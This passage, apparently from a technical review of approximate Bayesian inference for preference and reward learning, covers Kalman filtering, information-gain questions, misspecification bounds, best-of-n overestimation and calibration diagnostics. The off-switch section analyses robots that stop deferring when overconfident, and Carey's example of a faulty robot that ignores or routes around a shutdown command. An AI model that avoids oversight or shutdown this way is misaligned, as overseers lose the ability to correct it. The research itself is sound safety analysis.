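An extended Kalman filter keeps a single Gaussian and updates it by formula. It treats the answer y, which is 1 for option A and 0 for option B, as a predicted probability plus Gaussian noise, and it replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with its tangent at the current mean. When the only unknown is the difference in reward d, with mean m and variance P, an update works as follows.

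1. Predict the probability of A: p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).
2. Find the slope of the curve there: h = p × (1 − p).
3. Compute the gain, K = P × h/(h² × P + V), where V is the variance assumed for the noise.
4. Move the mean to m + K × (y − p) and reduce the variance to P × V/(h² × P + V).

The new variance doesn't depend on the answer, so a surprising answer narrows the belief as much as an expected one. A surprising answer may also barely move the mean, because the slope is nearly zero where the filter's prediction is nearly certain. Suppose m is 6, the standard deviation is 2, and the principal picks B. The exact posterior mean falls from 6 to 2.6. With V fixed at 0.07, the filter's mean falls only to 5.8, even if the filter recalculates the tangent several times.

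The fixed V causes most of this error. If V were p × (1 − p), the variance implied by the Bradley–Terry model, the mean would fall to 2.0. But a fixed V also makes the filter less sensitive to accidental answers. If the human model included a 7 percent rate of accidentally reversed answers, the exact mean would fall only to 5.5. The smaller update under a fixed V is therefore partly an approximation error and partly an unstated change to the human model.

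### The information-gain rule

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, introduced the question rule that many of these systems use. It chooses the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward function the most. For a question with two options, let p be the probability of the first option under a given reward function, and H(p) the entropy of the answer, which is one bit when both options are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. Then

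information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

with both averages taken over the posterior. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain if the system knew the reward function, because the principal's choices are noisy.

Both terms are necessary. Bıyık and colleagues proved that an earlier rule, volume removal, gives its highest possible score to a question with identical options, since nobody can predict the answer. In their user studies, people found information-gain questions easier to answer.

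The train example shows how a lost candidate changes the questions. The table gives the information gain, in bits, after the principal's first two choices.

| Question | Exact posterior | After losing Thrift |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or quiet? | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Fast or cheap? | 0.079 | 0.048 |
| Cheap or quiet? | 0.049 | 0.010 |

Both posteriors lead to the same next question, "fast or quiet?" Suppose the assistant asks it three times and the principal picks quiet each time, which a principal with Thrift's preferences would do 30 percent of the time. Haste is now unlikely, so under the exact posterior the best question becomes "cheap or quiet?", which would reveal a principal with Thrift's preferences. Under the posterior that omits Thrift, that question appears to provide only 0.002 bits of information, so the assistant keeps asking about the fast train.

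### Noise in the estimated gain

In practice, systems estimate the averages from M draws from the posterior. When p varies only moderately, the gain (in natural units, which are 1.44 bits each) is approximately

variance of p / (2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the average of p. The estimator measures the spread of the draws around their own average, which makes the variance too small by a factor of 1 − 1/M in expectation. The estimated gain is therefore about 1 percent too low with 100 draws and 20 percent too low with 5. This bias does little harm, because to this order it shrinks every question's gain by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

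Random error does change the ranking. If p is roughly Gaussian, the estimated gain has a relative standard deviation of about 14 percent with 100 draws and 71 percent with 5. Suppose one question is 20 percent more informative than another and their errors are independent. The less informative question then ranks higher 18 percent of the time with 100 draws and 43 percent of the time with 5, which is close to chance. In practice, a system usually scores all its questions with the same draws, so their errors are correlated and the ranking may be more reliable.

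When a robot estimates the value of many possible questions, the highest estimate also tends to be too high. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a robot should stop asking when the burden of even the best question outweighs its value, but a robot that overestimates that value will continue too long. They also proved that choosing one question at a time is nearly as good as planning the whole sequence, but they explicitly ignored sampling error.

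### PreferenceEKF

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) combined the extended Kalman filter with information-gain questions in a method called PreferenceEKF. The reward model was a neural network with several thousand weights, too many for a filter to track conveniently, so Zhou and Biyik restricted the filter to 200 directions in the space of weights. They found these directions by training the network on eight labelled comparisons and recording how its weights changed. The filter therefore assigns zero probability to any reward function that requires the weights to change in another direction, whatever answers it receives.

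Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including running robots, a robotic hand and mazes. For each method, a simulated annotator answered 60 questions after the eight initial comparisons, getting roughly 5 to 15 percent wrong. They used log-likelihood to score each method's predictions of new preferences throughout learning, and averaged the scores over 12 runs per task. The differences below are in the normalised area under the resulting learning curve.

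| Method | Lead of PreferenceEKF | Benefit of chosen over random questions |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | – | 0.01 (not significant) |
| MCMC on the last layer | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.03 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Laplace | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | 0.25 | −0.02 (not significant) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the methods and matched the fourth. It was also much faster, taking 12 minutes compared with roughly five times that for the ensemble, about six hours for Laplace and 13 hours for MCMC. Much of this speed advantage comes from processing only the latest answer, whereas the other methods retrained on all the answers. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training to match, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn, but MCMC still worked.

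PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. These figures come from three runs on one task. They don't establish that the posterior was accurate, since there was no reference posterior and the results were sensitive to the noise variances the researchers chose. Predictions improved for a few questions and then steadily got worse with a wide prior and a small V, and they barely improved with a narrow prior and a large V.

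One of these settings gives some protection against early errors. Before each answer, the filter adds 0.0001 to the variance in every direction, so later answers can still change the belief. Over 60 questions this adds 0.006, compared with a starting variance of 0.07. Zhou and Biyik found that much larger additions stopped the model from learning at all.

No method did well on labels from a crowd of real people, and choosing the questions didn't improve any method's results. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had several distinct sets of preferences, which one Gaussian can't represent. But the ensemble and MCMC also failed, and neither is limited to a Gaussian, so a more likely common cause is the human model's assumption that a single reward function explains everyone's answers. If so, the exact posterior would also have failed.

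Zhou and Biyik then used the learned reward models to train controllers from recorded behaviour. The controllers performed about equally well despite the differences in the table, and they matched or did slightly worse than controllers trained on the true reward. This is only weak evidence that the differences between the posteriors don't matter, because training from recordings can produce good behaviour even with a poor reward function if the recordings are good enough.

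### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A system can also choose the situation in which an expert demonstrates a task. Bajgar and colleagues designed a rule for this choice in their 2025 work on active inverse reinforcement learning. They aim for a policy that, with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ, has an expected return within ε of the best policy's. In each state, the current policy's action may be optimal, nearly optimal or clearly worse than some alternative. The rule selects the demonstration expected to provide the most information about which of these is true across the states.

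They proved that until the policy meets the target, at least one state offers a minimum amount of information. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the policy must eventually meet the target. The bound on how long this takes is extremely loose. For a 10×10 gridworld with five actions, β of 4, and ε and δ both 0.1, it allows about nine trillion demonstrations. In the experiments, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the target within 50 queries, each revealing a single action.

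The proof does rule out getting stuck. An earlier rule, which requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, got stuck in a test gridworld containing a "jail" that no action could leave. The expert acted at random there, so the rule requested a demonstration from the jail every time, and these demonstrations provided no useful information. This is the same mistake as asking about identical options. The new rule found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

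The guarantee applies to the exact posterior, so it depends on accurate inference. Suppose a policy's loss is roughly normal under the exact posterior and has a 15 percent chance of exceeding ε. Under an approximate posterior with the right mean but half the standard deviation, that chance would be 2 percent, and the system would stop asking too early. Bajgar and colleagues tried AVRIL but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for active learning, so they used MCMC, which took between five seconds and five minutes after each demonstration. Their finding fits AVRIL's later failure to improve after ten queries in the August 2026 test.

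### When questions correct an early error

Well-chosen questions can correct a shifted mean. If the assistant's estimate of the ideal temperature is too low but its belief is wide enough, it asks about temperatures near its estimate, and the answers consistently indicate that the ideal is higher. This works because the answers to the questions it considers informative depend on the quantity it has misestimated.

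An error becomes entrenched when it also makes the question that would reveal it look useless, as happened with the cheap train. The theory of Thompson sampling shows how much loss this can cause. This method draws one reward function from the posterior, acts as if it were true, and learns from the result. In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) proved that with draws from the exact posterior, the total loss over T rounds of preference learning grows only as √T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) studied the simpler problem of choosing repeatedly among a few options with unknown rewards. They showed that even a small inference error, if it never shrinks, can make the total loss grow in proportion to T. The system then keeps losing about the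 same amount per round because it tries the better option too rarely or the worse one too often.

These are worst cases. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) shows that controlling the sum of the KL divergences in both directions prevents them, but keeping only one of the two small is not enough. Variational inference usually minimises only KL(q || p).

Phan and colleagues found that for some kinds of inference error, a little forced exploration reduces the loss, even when the error is large. The equivalent in preference learning is to ask some questions at random. This might do little harm, since random questions worked almost as well as chosen ones for PreferenceEKF. Random questions help only if the answers can still change the belief. They would correct a Gaussian that is somewhat too narrow, but a particle filter that has lost Thrift also needs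 a way to add it back.

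## How errors in inference become errors in behaviour

An error in the posterior affects the principal only if it changes what the system does. In the train example, leaving out the normalising terms makes Haste look the most likely candidate, but the assistant still books the quiet train, whose average score is 2.28 against the fast train's 2.24. If the assistant then observes the principal taking the fast train on another trip, where the only alternative is the cheap one, the exact averages become 2.56 for quiet and 1.85 for fast. Without the normalising terms they are 2.10 and 2.76, so the assistant books the fast train when it should book the quiet one.

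### Harmless errors and reversed choices

A system that can learn nothing more before it acts needs only the average reward of each option, so the width of its posterior makes no difference. Errors in those averages are also harmless if they leave the options in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a result that identifies which changes to a reward function preserve its ranking of all policies. Only three kinds do, alone or combined: multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping that action's average the same.

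The size of an error in the inferred rewards is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers greatly but leaves the decisions the same. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but turns the best policy into the worst. Skalse and Abate avoid this problem by removing differences that don't affect how policies rank and scaling both reward functions to a standard length before measuring the distance between them.

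An approximation can change which plan looks best because it rarely rescales all values equally. Suppose a plan can satisfy either one preference that the principal expressed in ten out of ten comparisons, or three others that were each expressed in eight out of ten. With the prior used earlier, the exact values are 3.37 for the unanimous preference and 2.58 for the other three together. The Laplace approximation gives 2.34 and 2.46, which reverses the choice, even though it ranks the options correctly within each comparison. Larger errors can make behaviour much worse, as when planning with AVRIL's average rewards did worse than acting at random.

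### How far a small error can spread

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a small error in the human model can distort the inferred reward. They considered systems that choose the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. They measured the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

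Their worst-case result applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. They construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is still more than half the largest possible. The constructed person greatly overvalues a narrow range of actions around each recorded one, but only if their reward parameters have one particular value. These ranges are so narrow that they contain almost no probability, so the divergence from the model stays small. But they contain all the demonstrations, and in one example the bias multiplies the weight there by a billion.

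Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the recorded actions exactly. They also proved a limit on the error under two assumptions. A single set of parameters must fit the data best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the divergence averaged over the states the person visits.

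With unlimited data, the argument is short. Let p be the real behaviour, q(θ) the model's behaviour with reward parameters θ, θ* the true parameters and θ′ the best-fitting ones. Then

(c/2) × |θ′ − θ*|² ≤ E_p[log q(θ′)] − E_p[log q(θ*)] = KL(p || q(θ*)) − KL(p || q(θ′)) ≤ KL(p || q(θ*))

The left-hand inequality holds because the average log-probability peaks at θ′ and curves down from there. The right-hand one holds because a KL divergence is never negative.

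The same argument can be applied with q as the likelihood that an algorithm computes, instead of a theory of human behaviour, and p as the exact Boltzmann model. The bound then also covers approximation error, but only if the approximate likelihood keeps the required curvature and its probabilities add up to the same total for every reward function. If the total instead varies as S(θ), the right-hand side gains the term log(S(θ′)/S(θ*)), which can be large.

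Leaving out the normalising term violates both conditions when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The total changes with the weights, and the log-likelihood is linear in the weights, so it has no curvature. The maximum rule also violates the condition on totals, since its totals differ by a factor of four between the two reward functions in the cup example. A Bradley–Terry likelihood meets that condition because its two-part normalising term is exact.

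The worst-case result has a counterpart in approximation. No adversary chooses an algorithm's errors, but they can still cluster around the data. In guided cost learning, when a sample contained nothing like the demonstrations, training could raise the demonstrations' reward without limit, which made the estimate wrong exactly where there was evidence.

The bound applies only to the single best-fitting reward function, so it doesn't limit errors in the rest of the posterior. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, studied how an error in the log-likelihood changes the whole distribution. A small enough error changes it only slightly, but an error of a given size generally has a larger effect when the posterior is more concentrated. Suppose the posterior is spread evenly over one percent of the prior, and an approximation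 adds one unit of log-likelihood to half of that region. The error averages only 0.005 units over the prior, but it changes the posterior probabilities of the two halves from 50% each to 73% and 27%.

Hong and colleagues' experiments support the more hopeful of their results. In small gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who misjudged how the world works, cared too little about the future or were still learning the task. Smaller errors in the human model consistently led to smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a policy to imitate ten real players of the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As they moved the human model towards this policy, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

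In these experiments the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so a small error in that number is a small error in the goal. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit the data equally well and the distance between parameters is a poor guide to behaviour. They also criticise the curvature assumption. Hong and colleagues showed that it can fail even on a 3×3 grid, where moving up was best for low and high values of the reward parameter but not for values in between. Skalse and Abate conclude that without these assumptions, very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. The experiments are good evidence that common human biases do limited damage in simple tasks, but weak evidence that the same holds for a reward function with many parameters.

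### Choosing the highest estimate

A system that chooses the option with the highest estimated value tends to choose one it has overestimated. Suppose ten options are equally good and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is on average 1.54 too high, even though each estimate is unbiased before the choice.

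The consequences depend on what kinds of error are possible. In the table, a language model produces n responses whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and a reward model scores each one with an independent standard normal error. The last column adds a rare error that raises the score of one response in a thousand by ten points. Subtracting 0.01 from every score would return the average error to zero without changing which response is chosen.

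| Responses | Score of the chosen one | Its true quality | True quality with rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

With ordinary errors, the score overstates quality by a factor of two, but searching more responses still finds better ones. With rare mistakes, searching 1,000 responses gives a worse result than searching ten, because the larger search usually finds a wrongly scored response and chooses it.

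An exact posterior mean has no such bias if the prior and human model are right. In the ordinary case, the average true quality of responses with a given score is half that score, so the posterior mean for the best of ten responses averages 1.09, which matches their average true quality. Halving every score doesn't change which response is chosen, but the correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar responses and 2 for unfamiliar ones, a familiar response with a score of 2 has a posterior mean of 1.6, and an unfamiliar one with a score of 4 has a posterior mean of 0.8, so choosing by raw score picks the response with the lower expected quality.

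Approximation brings the bias back. A system might estimate the value of each of ten equally good options by averaging 50 independent posterior draws, with separate draws for each option. If each posterior has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.22 on average. The sampling errors are random, but because the system chooses the option with the highest estimate, it tends to overrate its choice for every principal.

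In a LessWrong post about their 2025 paper, Lukas Fluri and colleagues ask more generally when a reward model with a low average error on its training data is sure to produce a policy with low regret. Regret is the return lost relative to the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A small enough error guarantees low regret if the data give some probability to every action in every state, but the error allowed shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest action. If that probability is one in a billion, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error of less than about one 14-billionth of the range of rewards.

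A reward model can meet any fixed limit on average error and still be badly wrong about something rare. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose training data contain plenty of harmful answers in ordinary prose but almost none with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could score the emoji version highly with hardly any effect on its average error, and reinforcement learning could then teach the chatbot to give that answer. If the permitted error is 1 percent and there are at least 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, no training distribution can include enough of every style to rule this out. The usual penalty for departing from the original language model doesn't rule it out either if that model gives some bad response a low enough probability.

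Fluri and colleagues prove that a bad reward model with a low error exists, but they don't show how often training would find it. They call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. A posterior over reward functions could reduce the danger, because many functions that score ordinary answers similarly would score the emoji version differently. Averaging over them would reduce the effect of one function's mistake, but only if the approximate posterior includes the functions that differ and the prior doesn't favour the same mistake.

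### Waiting for approval

The width of the posterior matters when a system can check with the principal before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest case, in which a robot is considering an action whose utility for a person is unknown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

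If the person always decides correctly, waiting gives the robot U when U is positive and zero otherwise. Compared with the better of acting at once and switching off, waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The value of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. If U has a Gaussian distribution with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of waiting is σ × φ(μ/σ) − μ × Φ(−μ/σ). The table shows this value for μ = 1. The last column assumes that the person makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

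| Standard deviation | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 |

Suppose the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 2, an approximation gives 0.5, and asking the person carries a penalty of 0.1. If the person never errs, the robot should ask, because the answer is worth four times the penalty. Under the approximate posterior the answer appears almost worthless, so the robot acts without asking. It computes a 2 percent chance that the action is harmful when the exact chance is 31 percent, and it loses an average of 0.30 each time compared with asking. If the person sometimes errs, the overconfident robot would avoid asking even without the penalty, because it would expect the person's mistakes to do more harm than their corrections did good.

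A smaller error is enough to stop the robot from asking. If the mean is 1 and asking lowers utility by 0.1, asking is worthwhile only when the standard deviation is above about 1.07. The robot will therefore wrongly decide not to ask if its approximation gives less than 54 percent of the exact standard deviation. The independence assumption described earlier gives only 44 percent when two unknowns have a correlation of 0.9.

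Inflating the posterior to be safe has its own drawback, since a robot that is too uncertain asks about actions that are almost certainly fine. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the person gained most when the width of the robot's belief matched that of the correct posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced this gain more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested how the choice of approximation affects deference. They simulated 1,000 people, gave the robot 30 noisy comparisons from each, and computed the robot's best decision in four ways. The robot never deferred when it used a point estimate. The Laplace approximation, expectation propagation and the exact skewed posterior led to fairly similar decisions, with the skewed posterior's closest to optimal. They conclude that an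 approximate posterior is much better than none. The experiment is direct evidence that modest errors in the posterior's width can be tolerable, but it did not include a method that collapses the posterior as severely as AVRIL can.

They also proved that if communication carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will never defer, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who want a working off switch not to penalise the robot for asking.

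Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that all of this depends on the robot having the right model. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on an unknown fact about the person. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot computes 54 where the true value is −50. Even if the person gives perfect instructions, the average result is about −1.

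Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can ignore it. The faulty robot correctly infers that the person wants it to stop, but its reward function still ranks the risky action higher. Collecting more instructions would not correct this, because the error lies in how the robot converts facts about the person into reward. If the programmers force the robot to obey the command, the person can get an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and shutting the robot down if it chooses the risky one. But if the faulty robot can reach the same outcome by a route where the command is unavailable, it takes that route.

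Carey's example is misspecification, but he adds that designers will need many heuristics and approximations to implement a robot's beliefs, and that these must not prevent it from learning what matters. If a particle filter drops every reward function under which an action is harmful, the effect is the same as that of the programming error in his example, and the robot computes a value of exactly zero for waiting for approval. Carey favours a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that still works when the prior or the reward function is wrong. This module would also protect against approximation error, provided the robot had no incentive to remove or avoid it.

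### The human model or the computation

Researchers disagree about whether approximation error or the model of human behaviour deserves more attention. One view is that people are so much more complicated than the Boltzmann model that better computation would only give a closer approximation to the wrong answer. Skalse and Abate's results support this view, as does Zhou and Biyik's comparison, in which every method failed to learn from a crowd of real people.

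The strongest general argument that a wrong model matters more than approximate inference comes from Wang and Blei's *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (2019). They proved that as data accumulate, the predictions of variational inference converge to those of the exact posterior, while the error from a wrong model remains. This happens because both posteriors concentrate on the parameters that bring the model closest to the real source of the data. They also note that when the model is wrong, even the exact posterior's intervals can contain the truth far too often or far too rarely, so although a variational posterior is narrower, its coverage need not be worse.

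Their main theorem assumes that the number of unknowns stays fixed and that a single set of parameters fits best. Preference learning often violates both assumptions. More data can then make a variational approximation worse, as in the earlier example, where the demonstrations didn't measure the two actions' shared level.

The opposing view is that uncertainty contributes to safety only if the system computes it well. The off-switch calculation supports this, since even a robot with a perfect human model stops asking if its posterior is too narrow. Benavoli and colleagues' results suggest that the computation doesn't have to be exact. How accurate it needs to be depends on the decision. A rough posterior may be enough for choosing between two train journeys, but not for judging whether a rare disaster is likely enough to justify a question.

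Some inference errors even improve behaviour. Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward a robot loses by reasoning with the wrong list of alternatives, compared with a robot that has the right list. This error is misspecification, but it enters the inference in the same place as a poorly sampled normalising term. For every type of wrong list they tested, the median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its route. When the robot's list left out some of the person's options but both lists included the best one, the average loss was 0.04. When the robot's list added options that the person didn't have, the robot gained 0.04 on average.

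These two averages mirror each other because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns any harmful case into an equally helpful one, provided that the person would give the same demonstration from either list. Freedman and colleagues proved that the losses and gains then cancel out if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. A wrong list can therefore lead to a better route than the right one, for instance by making the robot more confident in a belief that happens to be true.

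The average loss was 2.06, and the largest 24.7, when each list contained options missing from the other and only the robot's list contained the best option. In the worst cases, the person's demonstration was the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest making the robot's list too long rather than too short, since this makes the helpful kind of error more likely and the disastrous kind less likely.

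A crude approximation can also cancel an error in the prior. Suppose the differences between options have a true standard deviation of 3, but the designer's prior uses 10. The table gives the estimated strength of a preference after one comparison, using the figures from the probit model.

| Prior standard deviation | Laplace | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (wrong) | 2.38 | 7.94 |
| 3 (right) | 1.42 | 2.27 |

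The right answer is 2.27. With the wrong prior, the Laplace approximation comes very close to it, while the exact computation is more than three times too high. Errors can also offset each other by luck in the extended Kalman filter, because it updates little on surprising answers, which can make up for a model of the human that leaves out accidental slips.

Two errors can cancel for one quantity but not for another. With the wrong prior, the Laplace approximation gives a 27 percent chance that the principal prefers the other option, while exact computation gives 3 percent, which is closer to the correct 10 percent. Relying on errors to cancel also makes the system harder to improve. Replacing Laplace with exact computation moves the estimate from 2.38 to 7.94, and correcting the prior while keeping Laplace moves it to 1.42. Either change alone makes the estimate worse, so a designer who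 tries them one at a time could reject both.

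## Detecting and correcting the error

A wrong human model, too little data and a poor approximation can all lead to the same mistake, so bad behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Researchers can isolate the approximation by replacing the real principal with a simulated one. They draw a reward function from the prior, generate feedback from the assumed human model, run the inference and compare the result with the reward function they drew. The prior and the human model are then correct by construction, so any consistent discrepancy comes from the algorithm or its code.

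One simulated principal is too few. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give an example with one unknown, which has a standard normal prior, and one measurement with a noise variance of 1. If the true value is 0 and the measurement happens to be 2.1, the exact posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations away. Faulty code that sets both variances to 10 returns the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24. The truth is then only half a standard deviation away, and the faulty code looks better than the correct code. (The paper prints the exact standard deviation as 0.5, which is actually the variance.)

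### Rank histograms

Simulation-based calibration repeats the comparison for many simulated principals.

1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate feedback from the human model.
3. Run the inference and take L independent draws from its posterior.
4. Choose a quantity, such as the reward of one option, and count how many of the L draws give it a lower value than the true reward function does. This count is the rank.
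5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the inference is exact, the true value is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to L among the posterior draws, because the true reward function and the draws come from the same distribution given the feedback.

Suppose the exact posterior is normal and the algorithm returns a normal distribution with an error in its width or mean. The table shows how often the true value falls in each fifth of the algorithm's posterior.

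| Algorithm's posterior | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Half the right standard deviation | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% |
| Double the right standard deviation | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% |
| Mean half a standard deviation too low | 9% | 14% | 18% | 23% | 37% |

The histogram is U-shaped when the inferred distribution is too narrow and has a hump in the middle when it is too wide. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) gives the same interpretation. If the mean is too low, the histogram slopes upwards because most of the draws fall below the truth. Large errors are visible after about 100 simulated principals, but smaller ones require more. For example, a standard deviation that is 10 percent too small puts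 22.4 percent of the ranks in each outer fifth instead of the expected 20 percent, and that excess reaches two standard errors only after about 1,000 simulated principals.

Correlated draws also produce a U shape, even when the sampler is correct. Talts and colleagues therefore keep only widely spaced steps of a Markov chain. If the U shape remains, they take it as strong evidence that the chain isn't exploring the posterior properly.

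In their experiments, the test caught errors in standard software. An automatic variational method failed the test on a simple linear regression, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo failed on a model of eight schools with related effects, because it rarely reached the region where the schools hardly differ. A system that pools feedback from several people in the same way could overstate how much their preferences differ. A nested Laplace method showed a small bias in simulated HIV surveys, where the data carry little information because few people test positive. Preference comparisons are similarly unbalanced when nearly everyone chooses the same option.

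The main drawback is the amount of computation. On the 144-state grid discussed earlier, getting 100 effective draws for each of 1,000 simulated principals would take about 285 days on one processor with PolicyWalk and about 21 hours with ValueWalk. The simulations are independent, so they can run on many processors at once.

### Choosing what to rank

Simulation-based calibration can have the same weakness as QVIRL's coverage test, which an algorithm could pass by ignoring the feedback and returning the prior.

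*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that the check misses this error when the ranked quantities depend only on the parameters. It recommends also ranking quantities that involve the data, especially the likelihood. The feedback is usually more likely under the true reward function than under a random draw from the prior. With one comparison and a prior standard deviation of 3 in the probit model, this happens 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for draws from the correct posterior. The paper's version of the check also breaks ties at random, so it works for a short list of candidates like Haste, Thrift and Calm.

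The choice of ranked quantity matters even more for comparisons. The Laplace approximation understates the principal's preference whichever option they pick. If the ranked quantity is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the estimate is too low when the principal picks A and too high when they pick B, so the two errors partly mask each other. If it is the chosen option's reward minus the rejected one's, the estimate is too low in both cases and the errors no longer mask each other. The table shows results for both quantities using the Laplace approximation after one comparison, again with a prior standard deviation of 3.

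| Quantity ranked | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 22.5% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 18.3% | 22.5% |
| Chosen minus rejected | 10.4% | 17.6% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 34.6% |

The first row looks like slight overconfidence and would be hard to notice in 100 simulations. The second clearly shows that the approximation underestimates how much people prefer what they choose. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) proposed a looser test for variational inference in *Yes, but Did It Work?*. It checks only whether the histogram is symmetric, because a variational posterior can have a good centre even when its width is wrong. The first row would pass that test.

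### Checks on one principal's posterior

Simulation-based calibration measures average performance on data that the model generated. An algorithm can pass this test and still fail on one unusual principal's feedback, so a designer also needs checks that work on real feedback.

Stan's *Posterior Analysis*, a guide to a widely used statistics program, lists two difficulties with Markov chains: deciding when a chain has settled, and allowing for correlation between draws. R-hat addresses the first. It compares several chains with different starting points. If W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' means, then for long chains

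R-hat ≈ √(1 + B/W)

An R-hat near 1 means that the chains agree. Suppose the posterior for the principal who walks home past a bakery and a bookshop has peaks at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If two chains settle on each peak, the variance within chains (W) is 1, the variance between chain means (B) is 33, and R-hat is 5.9. The notes *mcmc diagnostics* give 1.1 as the usual limit, and statisticians have since tightened it to 1.01. According to the notes, passing is necessary but not sufficient for convergence.

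Chains can agree and still be wrong for two reasons. First, they may all have missed the same explanation. If one starting point in ten leads to the bookshop explanation, four chains will all miss it 66 percent of the time. Second, they may have converged to the wrong distribution. A planner that stops too early, a missing normalising term or a frozen set of features changes the target of every chain in the same way, so R-hat can't detect the error.

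Effective sample size measures whether there are enough draws for a given estimate. To estimate a 2 percent chance of harm with a typical error of 0.4 percentage points, a robot needs about 1,200 effective draws, far more than it needs to estimate an average reward. But software estimates effective sample size from the chain's own movements, so a chain that explores the bakery explanation quickly and never finds the bookshop explanation still gets a high value.

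A Gaussian or variational posterior has no chains to compare, but it does have a formula q(r), so an algorithm can compute an importance ratio for each draw:

w(r) = P(D | r) × P(r) / q(r)

As in MCMC, P(D) drops out. The ratios would all be equal if q were the exact posterior, but if q is too narrow, a few draws in its tails get enormous ratios. The Pareto k diagnostic measures how heavy the tail of the ratios is by fitting a standard heavy-tailed curve to the largest ones. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) recommends distrusting estimates when k is above 0.7. The limit is lower with fewer than about 2,000 draws, and is 0.5 with 100 draws.

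Pareto k measures how well q fits the whole joint distribution, so it may indicate a problem even when the averages are still good. It can also fail to detect a serious error. If q matches the bakery peak perfectly but covers nothing else, every draw has nearly the same ratio and k looks excellent, even though half the posterior is missing.

### Reference posteriors and real people

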